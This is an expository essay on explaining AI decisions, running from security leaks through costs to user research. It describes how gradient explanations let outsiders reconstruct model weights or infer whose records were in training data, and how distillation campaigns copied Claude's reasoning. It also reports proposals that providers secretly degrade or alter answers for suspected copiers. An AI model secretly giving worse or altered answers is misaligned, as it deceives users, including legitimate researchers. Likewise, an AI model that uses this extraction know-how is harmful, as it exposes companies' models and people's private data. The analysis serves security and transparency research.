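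A user who suspects a cause can also test it by changing the run. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which displays a coding agent's steps and lets the user start a new branch from any of them. In one case, a user who wanted a web page comparing several pieces of work saw from the trace that the agent had finished its investigation but failed to build the page, and that it needed permission to save files. The employee could branch from the point where the agent opened the applicant's file, remove the manager's note and let the agent continue. Because agents' choices are partly random, she would have to run the branch several times with the note and several times without it.

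## What an explanation can give away

An employee who can rerun a bank's agent with and without a manager's note can find out how much the note mattered. With the same tool, an applicant could learn what to leave out of the next application, and a rival bank could learn how the system makes decisions. Most of Schneider's desiderata call for telling people more, but security limits what a company can tell them. Schneider's example is a customer-support model that needs a lot of information about a product but shouldn't explain how the company makes it.

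An explanation can expose a negotiating position, the model, the records the model was trained on, or skills that a competitor wants to copy, and each needs different protection.

### Haggling over a car

Schneider's main evidence for the security desideratum is a study in which people negotiated with a language model. He writes in his survey that they asked for the model's decision criteria and systematically exploited the answers, but the study supports a weaker claim.

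In *Negotiating with LLMs*, Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse (2023) invited visitors at a public event to buy a used car from GPT-3.5. Both sides had the information that similar cars sold for $10,000 to $50,000. The model had instructions to negotiate hard and opened at $45,000. In 41 negotiations, the average price was about $21,700, with a standard deviation of $11,300. About a quarter of the participants failed to get below $30,000, the middle of the range, while about 10% paid less than $10,000. One participant got the car for free, and the model agreed to pay a tester $379.17.

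Some participants did ask for reasons. One asked what would keep the price below $22,000, and the model suggested buying the car without a warranty or extras. A human seller would be unlikely to give a buyer such arguments. The participants didn't use them to lower the price, but the researchers showed that a buyer could use the model's explanations this way. When the model listed the factors behind its price of $37,000, the researchers demanded $5,000 off because the list didn't include the year of manufacture. The model agreed, although it hadn't yet said how old the car was.

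The researchers used the model's explanation to argue for a discount, but they got it because the model was willing to accept a bad argument. A better negotiator could have listed the same factors and refused. The lowest prices in the study came from other tactics, such as inventing defects. The study also had no comparison group in which the model withheld its reasons, so it can't show how much openness cost the seller.

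A stronger model would still need to keep some information private. Suppose its instructions set a minimum price of $30,000 and the buyer is willing to pay $40,000. A faithful answer to "Why won't you go lower?" might reveal the minimum, and the buyer could then hold out for it, which would cost the seller up to $10,000.

The bank has a similar problem when it tells an applicant that £3,000 less debt would have been enough for approval. The applicant might pay off £3,000, which makes the loan safer, or move the debt into a relative's name, which only improves the score. The bank can disclose the figure with less risk if it can check whether the applicant repaid the debt or moved it.

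### Recovering the model

Some explanations reveal the model along with the reason for a decision. A gradient explanation lists how quickly the output changes as each input changes. Suppose the bank scores applicants with a linear model, with income and debt in thousands of pounds:

score = 0.5 × income − 2 × debt − 10 × missed payments + 40

An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 14 and one missed payment scores 15 − 28 − 10 + 40 = 17. The gradient is (0.5, −2, −10), the bank's list of weights. The weighted inputs add up to −23, so the constant is 17 + 23 = 40. The applicant can therefore recover the whole model from one score and one gradient explanation. Someone who saw only scores would need four of them, from suitably different applicants, to work out the same four numbers. In general, recovering a linear model with d weights and a constant takes d + 1 outputs alone, but only one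 output with its gradient.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved a related result for neural networks of the form

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0),

where the sum runs over h hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the d inputs and replaces negative results with zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays the same. When one unit switches, the gradient changes by exactly that unit's contribution. If the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, an algorithm can recover an equivalent network with high probability from about h log h queries, up to a constant factor. This number doesn't depend on d. With plain outputs, the number of queries has to grow at least in proportion to d × h.

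Returning gradients reduces the number of queries needed to work out a network's weights, because each query supplies more numbers. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights. A query that returns only an output supplies one number, but a query that also returns a gradient supplies 785, so 100 of those could be enough.

Milli and colleagues also trained copies of image classifiers and compared how many queries they needed:

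| Model they copied | With gradients | With outputs alone |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network for handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional network for handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional network for small photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries needed only about tenfold. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at slightly altered copies of an input to give a cleaner explanation, revealed the model almost as quickly as raw gradients did.

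None of this shows that anyone could rebuild a large language model from its explanations. The theorem covers two-layer networks, the experiments used image classifiers, and the advantage shrank as the models became more complex. Commercial language models also usually return text rather than gradients, and an explanation such as "the debt figure came from page two" contains far too little information to recover billions of weights.

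### Revealing whose records a model learned from

Membership inference means working out whether a record was in a model's training data. If a lender trained a model only on borrowers who had missed payments, anyone who learned that a neighbour's record was in the training data would also learn that the neighbour had missed a payment.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether gradient explanations make it easier to work out if a record was in the training data. Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundary away from the records it learns from. A small change to one of those records has little effect on the prediction, so the numbers in its explanation are small and similar. Records the model hasn't seen are more likely to lie near the boundary, where the numbers vary more.

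The researchers ran 100 tests on each of six datasets. Half the records in each test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did gradients reveal membership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Photographs, 100 categories | 97% | 29% | No |
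| Photographs, 10 categories | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetes patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |

The last two models did about as well on new records as on their training records, which suggests that they had memorised little. The photograph models had memorised a lot, but their gradients varied too much from one picture to the next to be a reliable sign of whether a picture was in the training data.

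When the researchers knew the size of the model's error on a record, the explanation added no information about membership. The model's confidence in each label was nearly as revealing as its error. Explanations therefore matter most when a service otherwise returns only a label, such as when a bank sends an applicant only a rejection and a chart explaining it.

Explanations that show training examples are much riskier. Shokri and colleagues studied a method that uses influence functions to pick the training examples that most affected a prediction. It often picked the same record whose prediction it was explaining, and on data with many features the researchers could recover almost the entire training set. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so members of minorities were at particular risk. Protecting training data therefore conflicts with tracing lineage, because a tool that traces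 the six-month sentence to another lender's old letter may show that letter to the bank.

SmoothGrad didn't reveal membership in these tests, although it had done almost nothing to protect the model in Milli's tests. The researchers attribute the membership result to SmoothGrad's use of unrealistic inputs, which may also make its explanations less accurate. A company that wants to protect both its model and its customers' records has to test the two protections separately.

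Later researchers found other leaks. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks through explanations, reports that a simple surrogate built to explain a whole model can reveal more easily than the model itself whether a record was in the training data. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes work in which outsiders inferred race or gender from explanations, reconstructed faces, and recovered private inputs from Shapley values. A chart of Shapley credits could therefore expose parts of an applicant's file to someone who never saw it.

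One defence is differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that no single record can affect the result much. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible explanations,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

where M is the procedure that produces the explanation. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. A smaller ε gives more privacy but usually requires more noise, which makes the explanation less accurate. Milli and colleagues thought it unclear whether this approach could also stop people from reconstructing the model.

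The main experiments here used classifiers, so they don't show how much an explanation adds to what a generative model already reveals. A generative model can leak its training data without explaining anything, as ChatGPT did when it reproduced song lyrics in the GEMA case.

### Reasoning text as training material

A competitor can imitate a model without its weights by training its own model on the outputs. This is called distillation, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Schneider's early example of outsiders doing this is Alpaca, a 2023 model whose developers trained it on text from one of OpenAI's models. This saved them the expense of collecting examples from people.

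Reasoning text is especially useful for training a second model to imitate the first. If the bank's model writes only "reject", a second model can learn to give the same answer in similar cases. If the bank's model also writes out how it compared the applicant's income, debts and history with the lending policy, the second can learn steps that apply to many other cases. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, calls chains of thought a prime target and notes that developers typically hide the full text from users.

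Companies report copying on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). China rejects such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

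Some of the requests that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. The bank employee makes much the same request when she asks why the letter leaves out the right to appeal. Claude's explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. Such an explanation can be of little use to the employee but still valuable to a competitor, who needs reasoning that leads to good answers, whether or not Claude used it.

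Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before it responds, to make copied text less useful for training. The company also encrypts the full reasoning and can require suspicious customers to verify their identity. But hiding the reasoning protects only part of a model's value. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a February 2026 letter in which OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese developers had moved beyond extracting chains of thought and were also generating synthetic data, cleaning it on a large scale and training models on preferences between answers.

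### The dispute over secrecy

Developers defend secrecy partly as a way to protect their investment. A company has less reason to spend heavily on a model if others can copy its abilities cheaply. Developers also defend secrecy on safety grounds. Anthropic says that its safeguards don't carry over to models that others distil from Claude. In its own research, distillation could help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects.

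Secrecy can also protect users. A model's reasoning about a loan application may include a guarantor's debts or a manager's private note, so the bank can't simply send all of it to the applicant.

These arguments come from companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. As Computer Weekly points out, the American developers also face accusations of training on other people's work without permission. The safety argument could still be right, but this is a reason to want evidence from outside the companies, which secrecy makes harder to get.

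Much of the independent research on chains of thought uses open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, because anyone can read their reasoning in full. With a commercial model, a researcher may get only a summary, which could leave out what the researcher is looking for. In Young's tests, models often mentioned a planted cue in their reasoning but not in their final answer. If a summary doesn't mention the cue, its reader can't tell whether the full reasoning did. The applicant has the same problem on a smaller scale, since an undisclosed reason is hard to contest.

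Some defences go further than hiding text. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the US agencies suggest that providers respond to suspected distillation by limiting the depth of the reasoning or reaching correct information through different reasoning paths. Providers can also move suspected operators to weaker models without telling them and, in confirmed cases, secretly alter the answers.

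These measures could mislead customers whom a provider wrongly suspects of distillation. Anthropic describes large numbers of repetitive requests about a narrow subject as a hallmark of distillation, and many explanation methods produce the same pattern. To find out which instruction makes its letters harsh, the bank might generate 100 letters for each of dozens of slightly different prompts. If the provider switched the bank to a weaker model halfway through, the bank would attribute the change in its letters to its prompt.

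Anthropic also looks for other signs, such as coordination across many accounts, and says it wants to avoid making Claude worse for legitimate customers. But it has tightened checks on educational accounts and security research programmes, because people often used them to set up fraudulent accounts. Efforts to stop distillation therefore place some of the burden on outside researchers, even though the Frontier Model Forum says that safeguards shouldn't impede legitimate research.

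### Showing more to some people than to others

A company doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and explaining nothing. The European Union's AI Act already gives the public, companies that build on a model and the AI Office different amounts of information about general-purpose models. A bank and its model provider could divide up the explanation of a rejection letter in a similar way:

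| Person | What they could see | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The main reasons, the facts behind them and a change that would have reversed the decision | Roughly where the bank draws the line in one case |
| Bank employee | The applicant's file, the bank's instructions and a summary of the model's reasoning | The bank's lending policy and other people's details in the file |
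| Independent auditor, under a duty of confidentiality | The full reasoning, records of earlier decisions and, where needed, the model's internals | Nearly everything, if the auditor is careless or dishonest |

An auditor with this access could check whether the summary left out the manager's hostile note, and the provider would not have to publish text that a competitor could train on. Part of the technology already exists. Anthropic says that Claude can return a reference to its full reasoning instead of the text, and that Anthropic's software can later use the reference to look up the reasoning. A provider could keep such records for a fixed period and open one to an auditor when an applicant disputes a decision.

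Companies could also limit the number of explanations rather than their content. The reasoning behind one letter is of little use to a competitor, who needs many examples to copy the model, but it may matter a lot to the applicant. Releasing it in individual disputes would therefore give away little of the model's value. The limit would have to cover groups of accounts, since a distillation campaign can spread its requests over thousands of them. It would not protect the bank's linear scoring model, which a single gradient explanation reveals, or a seller's minimum price, which can be revealed in one sentence.

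Using an auditor brings back the problem of trust, because the applicant can't check the full reasoning and has to rely on someone who can. It therefore matters who chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor also has to examine the same system that customers use. If a provider weakens its answers whenever it sees thousands of similar requests, it has to exempt the auditor's tests, or the auditor will assess a model that the bank never used.

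## What explanations cost and who pays

A bank that keeps full records for an auditor has to store them and pay someone to read them. Schneider lists cost as a desideratum partly because of such expenses and partly because competitors can learn from a company's explanations. He bases the point about expenses on *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, in which Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) argue that explanations are useful to society only when their total benefits exceed their total costs.

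The main costs of explanations are computing, expert labour, the user's time and legal compliance, and they fall on different people. The bank pays for most of the computing through its bill from the model provider. AI developers and research funders pay the experts who study what happens inside models. The bank also pays its employee for the time spent reading explanations, but the applicant reads them unpaid. Suppliers and users of AI systems share the cost of compliance and can pass some of it on in their prices.

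### Counting model runs

Computing exact Shapley values for a prompt with 100 parts would take 2¹⁰⁰ model runs, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion runs a second, this would take about 40 trillion years.

Researchers therefore test only a sample of the combinations. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) measured how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect a model's answers. It used KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to the sampled results. With 200 combinations for each of 285 questions, the main experiment took 57,000 runs per model. Two follow-up studies brought the total for five models to about 1,425,000. The sample was large enough to detect the adjectives with the biggest effects, and developers can reuse the results when they write new prompts. If the bank wants to explain one letter to one applicant, it can't spread the computation over many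 uses in this way.

In mid-2026, a task with 250,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens cost $1.85 on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through GitHub's coding service, according to AI Central's *The Agentic Bill Comes Due*. If an output token costs six times as much as an input token, this works out at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those rates, a run that reads a 3,000-token prompt and writes a 300-token letter costs 2.4 cents.

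| Method | Model runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values, 100 parts | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | About $3 × 10²⁸ |
| Sample of 1,000 combinations | 1,000 | $24 |
| Sample of 200 combinations | 200 | $4.80 |
| Exact Shapley values, 5 parts | 32 | $0.77 |
| Leave-one-out, 5 parts | 6 | $0.14 |

These figures assume one letter per combination and one property, such as harshness. Because letters vary by chance, the bank might want ten for each combination, which would raise the cost of the 1,000-combination sample to $240. It could save the letters and score them for other properties later without paying to generate new ones.

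Written reasoning costs much less. At the same prices, 2,000 tokens of reasoning cost 6 cents, which is still more than six times the cost of writing the letter. A reasoning model writes this text anyway to improve its answer, so using it as an explanation adds almost nothing to the computing bill. But an employee who reads 250 words a minute would need about six minutes to read it. If her time costs the bank £30 an hour, that is £3 per letter.

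### Making attribution cheaper

Grouping the parts of a prompt saves the most computation. *Shapley in Context* (2026) explains how language models score the risks that large American companies disclose in their annual reports. The risk section averages about 13.5 pages but has five headings, so treating the text under each heading as one part reduces the exact Shapley calculation to 2⁵ = 32 runs of the model.

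The result shows which heading mattered but not which sentence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore start with large units and split the important ones into smaller ones. For example, a prompt with ten paragraphs of ten sentences each needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs to compare the paragraphs exactly and another 1,024 to compare the sentences in the most important paragraph, for a total of 2,048 runs instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The second stage can miss a sentence that matters only in combination with one from another paragraph.

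Another way to reduce computation is to choose a measure that simplifies the arithmetic. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among the sources behind an AI search engine's answer. It splits the answer into key points, has a language model score every source on every point, and values a group of sources by the highest score any of them gets on each point. With this rule, computing exact Shapley values from the scores takes little more than sorting them.

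For instance, three sources might score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on one key point. All three share the first 0.2 equally, the two higher-scoring sources share the next 0.3, and the best one gets the last 0.3. Their credits are about 0.07, 0.22 and 0.52, which add up to 0.8. Twenty sources and five key points require 100 short scoring steps, compared with about a million combinations of sources for an ordinary Shapley calculation. However, the rule gives no extra credit to two sources that support a point only when read together.

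The bank can also run the calculation on a smaller model. In AI Central's comparison, the task cost $1.85 on GPT-5.5 and about 28 cents on MAI-Code-1-Flash, a ratio of 6.7 to 1. At that ratio, the $24 sample would cost about $3.60. But the bank would then be explaining how the smaller model responds to its prompt, so it would have to repeat a few runs on the larger model to check that both respond the same way.

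A language model processes its prompt from left to right, so a provider can cache the calculations for an unchanged opening instead of repeating them. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) uses this by keeping the user's question at the start and varying only the clarifications after it. If the bank changes only the last 150 tokens of its 3,000-token prompt, the model reprocesses only 5% of it. Caching saves almost nothing if the bank changes the first sentence.

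Some shortcuts make the explanation less accurate. *llmSHAP* describes one that examines only a small window of neighbouring parts of the prompt at a time. A smaller window makes the calculation faster, but the credit assigned to each part may no longer satisfy the Shapley axioms.

The person who asks for an explanation increasingly pays for these runs directly. In June 2026, GitHub switched from counting requests to charging for tokens, because a quick question and a coding session of several hours had been using the same amount of a customer's allowance. One developer then reported that a single request on a large project had cost more than $6. A provider that charges a flat fee has a reason to limit expensive explanations, while customers who pay by the token have to decide whether each one is worth the money.

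### Looking inside a model

Attribution methods run automatically once someone has set them up, but tracing a model's internal mechanisms takes skilled people. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says this takes a few hours per prompt, even when the prompt has only tens of words. At £100 an hour, three hours of an expert's time would cost £300, and the bank's prompt is far longer than those Anthropic studied. The method also captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

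Researchers also need tools that break a model's activations down into features a person can recognise. In 2024, Google DeepMind released a free set of these tools, called Gemma Scope, for its Gemma 2 models. Training the tools took about 15% of the computing used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of activations. Any researcher can now use the tools without repeating that work. But a new model needs new tools, and outsiders can't build them for a commercial model whose activations they can't see.

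Automation could reduce the labour. Li and colleagues, for example, trained models to describe their own features, but someone still has to find out which descriptions are wrong. Work on old software shows how much work that can take. Thoughtworks' *Accelerating mainframe modernization with genAI* describes a car manufacturer that had to understand 15 million lines of COBOL, an old programming language, before it could replace them. Two full-time staff and an expert reviewer took an average of six weeks to understand 10,000 lines. When the company tried generative AI, its experts judged the results only 60% accurate.

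Thoughtworks found that the main bottleneck was the experts' availability, and that they spent some of their time reviewing inaccurate reports. Thoughtworks is a consultancy that sells a tool for this work, so it has a reason to stress the problem. Still, checking automatic explanations that are wrong 40% of the time can use up the hours they were supposed to save. Researchers who automate the study of neural networks could face the same difficulty, and they would have no retired programmer to ask what the network was meant to do.

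### Reading 800,000 lines

Most users never look inside a model, and the largest demand on them is usually the time they spend on its output. A project at GitHub shows how much time this can take. In 2026 Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led the conversion of the software that runs the agent in Copilot, GitHub's family of AI coding tools, from the programming language TypeScript to Rust. Coding agents wrote most of the new version, which has more than 800,000 lines. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the project took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of Toub's time. Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two, and his *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents.

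Assuming a reviewer could read 400 lines an hour, which is probably optimistic for careful work, reading all the code would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. At $100 an hour, this would cost $200,000, considerably more than the tokens. Understanding the code well enough to explain it could take far longer. The car manufacturer's two full-time staff spent about 480 hours on 10,000 lines, or roughly 21 lines an hour. At that rate, 800,000 lines would take one person about 19 years. Old, poorly documented COBOL is probably harder to follow than new Rust, so 19 years is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

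Toub's colleagues reviewed the work, but no human read all 800,000 lines (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). In another case, OpenAI reports that three engineers used its coding agents to build a program of about a million lines in five months. Reading each line once, at 400 lines an hour, would have taken 2,500 hours, roughly all the working time the three engineers had.

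### Tests and selective review

The Copilot team could leave most of the code unread because it was rewriting a program that already worked, and could test whether the new version behaved like the old one. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team split the work into 128 sets of changes and combined automated tests with human review. The team also kept releasing the software during the rewrite, so people were using the new parts long before it was complete.

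Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, went through a similar rewrite, into Rust, in 11 days. Willison (2026) explains that the developers could run Bun's existing tests unchanged on the new version because the tests were in a third language, TypeScript. Many of Bun's old bugs came from mistakes in managing memory, and Rust's compiler automatically rejects a large share of these. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, AI agents also reviewed every set of changes twice for faults before saving it.

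Tests catch only the problems that someone thought to test for. Vagabond Research's *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code* examines an AI-written database program of 576,000 lines that passed all its tests. Looking up one record among 100 took it about 1.8 seconds, about 20,000 times as long as the 0.09 milliseconds taken by SQLite, the widely used program it imitated. The reviewer found the fault by timing basic operations and then reading only the code behind the slow ones.

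Selective review of this kind greatly reduces reading time. If tests and measurements show that 5% of the Copilot code needs a human reader, an engineer has 40,000 lines to read, which takes 100 hours at 400 lines an hour. Reading all the code would take 2,000 hours. An explanation of what each part does, and of what the agent assumed when writing it, can help the engineer pick the right 5%. With a misleading explanation, the engineer would read the wrong part, and the 100 hours would achieve little.

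AI reviewers can narrow the search further. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) gives GitHub's own results for three levels of automatic review:

| Level | Median cost per review | Median time | Estimated share of issues caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | $0.19 | About 4 minutes | 57% |
| Balanced | $1.18 | About 4 minutes | 61% |
| Max | $7.90 | 12 minutes | 67% |

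For a change with two issues, moving from Lite to Max would catch 0.2 more issues on average for an extra $7.71. That is about $39 per additional issue, or less than half an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. The comparison is rough because GitHub tested Max only on its own and Microsoft's code, but tested Lite and Balanced on a much wider range. Even Max missed about a third of the issues. Balanced had the smallest share of comments that didn't point to a real problem, but that share was still a quarter, and someone had to read those comments too.

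Danjou's *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust* describes a port of a much smaller tool that took a month of review, even though the old version defined exactly what the new one had to do. A rejection letter is harder to check because there is no old version to compare it with, so the employee has to judge much of it herself. Explanations don't necessarily make this quicker. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, people with the conversational explainer took nearly three times as long as those without explanations and were not significantly more accurate.

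### Complying with the law

Some explanations have to exist whether or not the user wants to spend time on them. Beaudouin and colleagues separate legal requirements from operational ones, such as a customer who needs an explanation before certifying a product as safe. Laws often demand explanations without specifying how detailed they should be. The researchers propose three steps for deciding this:

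1. Establish the context, meaning who will receive the explanation, how people use the system, how much harm it could do and what the law requires.
2. Find out which technical methods are available.
3. Choose how much to explain about the system in general and about individual decisions, taking costs into account.

They identify seven kinds of cost, including the expense of creating and storing decision logs. In one example, a partly self-driving car fails to slow down for a cyclist. At that moment, the driver only needs to know that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist. Engineers investigating a crash need a detailed record of how the car made its decisions, which would overwhelm the driver.

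The bank could save money the same way, by storing the prompt, the file and the model version for every letter and running an expensive analysis only when an applicant disputes one. At $24 each, analysing 100,000 letters a year would cost $2.4 million. If applicants dispute 0.5% of the letters, analysing only those would cost $12,000, plus storage. This works only if the provider keeps the old model available, because a newer one may respond differently to the same prompt.

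Official estimates cover compliance as a whole and don't price explanations separately. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, its impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000, or around 4% of the system's value, for a high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking that the system complied could add €3,000 to €7,500. Organisations using such a system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight. Over a few years, staff time is therefore the largest of these costs. The estimates predate the widespread use of generative models, whose longer outputs could take much more time to oversee.

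### When an explanation is worth buying

A simple rule is to buy an explanation if

p × A > C,

where p is the probability that the output is wrong, A is the average harm that the explanation would avoid if it is, and C is the total cost, including the reader's time. Suppose 2% of the bank's letters contain a serious mistake that does £500 of harm, and an explanation helps the employee catch half of them. Then A is £250 and the expected benefit is 0.02 × £250 = £5 per letter. If the explanation takes three minutes to read, at £30 an hour, it costs £1.50 plus a few pence for computing, so it is worth buying.

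If the model improves and only 0.5% of letters contain such a mistake, the benefit falls to £1.25 and the explanation is no longer worth reading for every letter. The bank could still use it for letters that are more likely to be wrong or would do more harm if they were. A £20 attribution analysis would be too expensive for a single letter at either error rate. If it helped the bank fix a prompt behind 10,000 letters, it would cost only 0.2p per letter.

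The bank can estimate the average error rate by checking a sample of letters, but p for a particular letter is much harder to know. The model's stated confidence is a poor estimate of it, especially on hard questions. The expected benefit of an explanation also depends heavily on guesses about rare disasters. If one letter in 100,000 leads to a £10 million lawsuit that an explanation would have prevented, the expected benefit is £100 per letter. If the rate is one in 10 million, it is £1. The bank has no practical way to tell these rates apart in advance.

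A can be negative, because an explanation can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment. A bank whose explanations had this effect would spend money on them and let more mistakes through. The rule also leaves out the opposite error, in which an explanation leads the employee to reject a correct letter. To include it, the bank would have to subtract the cost of those rejections from the benefit.

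Whoever pays for an explanation is often not the one who benefits. If a mistake does £500 of harm to the applicant but costs the bank only £50 in handling a complaint, the bank's own benefit from the explanation is 50p, and it won't spend £1.50 to get it, even though the combined benefit to the bank and the applicant is well above that cost. Beaudouin and colleagues avoid this problem by counting benefits to society as a whole, but a company has little reason to do so unless the law requires it or its customers demand it.

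Some people are also owed a reason even when the decision is probably right. Beaudouin and colleagues note that explanations can help people exercise a constitutional right to contest government decisions. Someone refused a benefit needs the reason to decide whether to appeal. A rule that multiplies harm by the probability of error gives that need almost no weight when errors are rare.

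## How technical and social research judge explanations

A person who loses a benefit because of a system's decision needs reasons they can dispute, while the system's developer needs to find the part that went wrong. An explanation can help one of them and be useless to the other, so researchers judge explanations by different tests depending on whom they are for.

### What people ask about generative tools

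*Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (Sun, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) reports on nine workshops with 43 software professionals at a large IT company. Each workshop followed a fictional programmer, Alex, whose team has just received a generative model. Depending on the workshop, the model translates code into another programming language, completes unfinished code or writes code from an English description. Participants saw real output from the models of the time and wrote down questions Alex would want answered. The researchers sorted these questions into 11 kinds, listed here from most to least frequent. The last column compares them with an earlier study of classifiers that support people's decisions.

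| Kind of question | Example | Prominent for classifiers? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | How specific does the request have to be? | No |
| Output | Will the model also write tests? | Yes |
| How the model works overall | How does it generate code? | Yes |
| Performance | How correct is the translation likely to be? | Yes |
| How to get a different result | How can Alex get more efficient code? | Yes |
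| Control | Can Alex choose which packages it uses? | No |
| Why or why not | Why didn't this input work? | Yes |
| Data | Where did the training code come from? | Yes |
| System requirements and impact | What hardware does it need? | No |
| Limitations | Which situations can't it handle? | No |
| What if | What happens if the input is invalid? | Yes |

About 16% of the questions were about input, while "why", the question most explanation methods are meant to answer, ranked only seventh. The difference from classifiers makes sense, because a loan application form fixes what goes into a credit classifier, while someone writing a prompt has to work out what to type.

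The four kinds of question that hadn't been prominent for classifiers are less new than they look. Questions about input and control appeared in older research on software that adapts to its surroundings, and people would ask about hardware with any programming tool. The ranking may also reflect when the researchers asked. Participants were introduced to the model through a story, before they had used it, and Sun and colleagues found that "why" questions usually followed a surprising output. A bank employee who has just noticed that a letter leaves out the right to appeal is more likely to ask why. Nearly all the participants had worked with AI before the study, and the tools date from 2022.

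The researchers then showed participants sketches of four features. One put a wavy underline beneath lines of code in which the model had low confidence. Participants thought it would direct their attention to weak code, but they also wanted to know why confidence was low and what the alternatives were, and to run the line themselves. Another highlighted the earlier text that had most influenced a piece of output. One participant valued it because "it's what trains me as the user to use the AI better". Much of what participants wanted from an explanation was help with their next attempt.

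In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) studied people whose work is much further from software. They interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care during their normal shifts. The staff wanted help wording the records they must keep, videos of tasks such as applying a bandage, and advice that sounded as if it came from a colleague. They would accept a longer explanation on quiet evening shifts, but wanted only the conclusion at busy times. Some recent immigrants avoided writing records because they feared making mistakes in German.

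None of the six nurses wanted to know how an algorithm worked. We can conclude little about nurses in general from so few people, and none of them was disputing an AI system's decision. A nurse who had to defend following a wrong dose recommendation might care a great deal about how the system arrived at it.

People in the same job differ too. Meske and colleagues cite work by Calisto and colleagues in which junior clinicians benefited from firm guidance, while senior ones preferred suggestions. They also cite a 2026 study by Cetinkaya and Krämer, who found that some users care most about explainability and others put fairness and reliability first.

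A single output can also have several audiences. Liao and Vaughan (2023) point out in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* that an article written with a model's help matters to its writer, its readers and the people it describes. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025), in *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs*, match explanations to four audiences. Developers get token-level attributions and activations, auditors get logs and justifications they can reproduce, experts such as doctors get causes and a measure of uncertainty, and patients get plain language. This scheme is a reasonable starting point, but it is based on a reading of the literature rather than tests with the four groups.

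### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation that researchers still use. Suppose the bank's model explains the missing appeal notice by saying that its instructions allowed only three sentences. Researchers could test this explanation at each level:

- **Automatic tests** need no people. A program removes the length limit, generates 100 letters and counts how many now include the notice.
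- **Simple tasks with lay people** replace the real job with something easier. Volunteers read the explanation and predict whether the model would include the notice in a longer letter.
- **Real tasks with real users** take place on the job. Bank employees work with the explanations for a month, and the researchers count how many letters go out without the notice.

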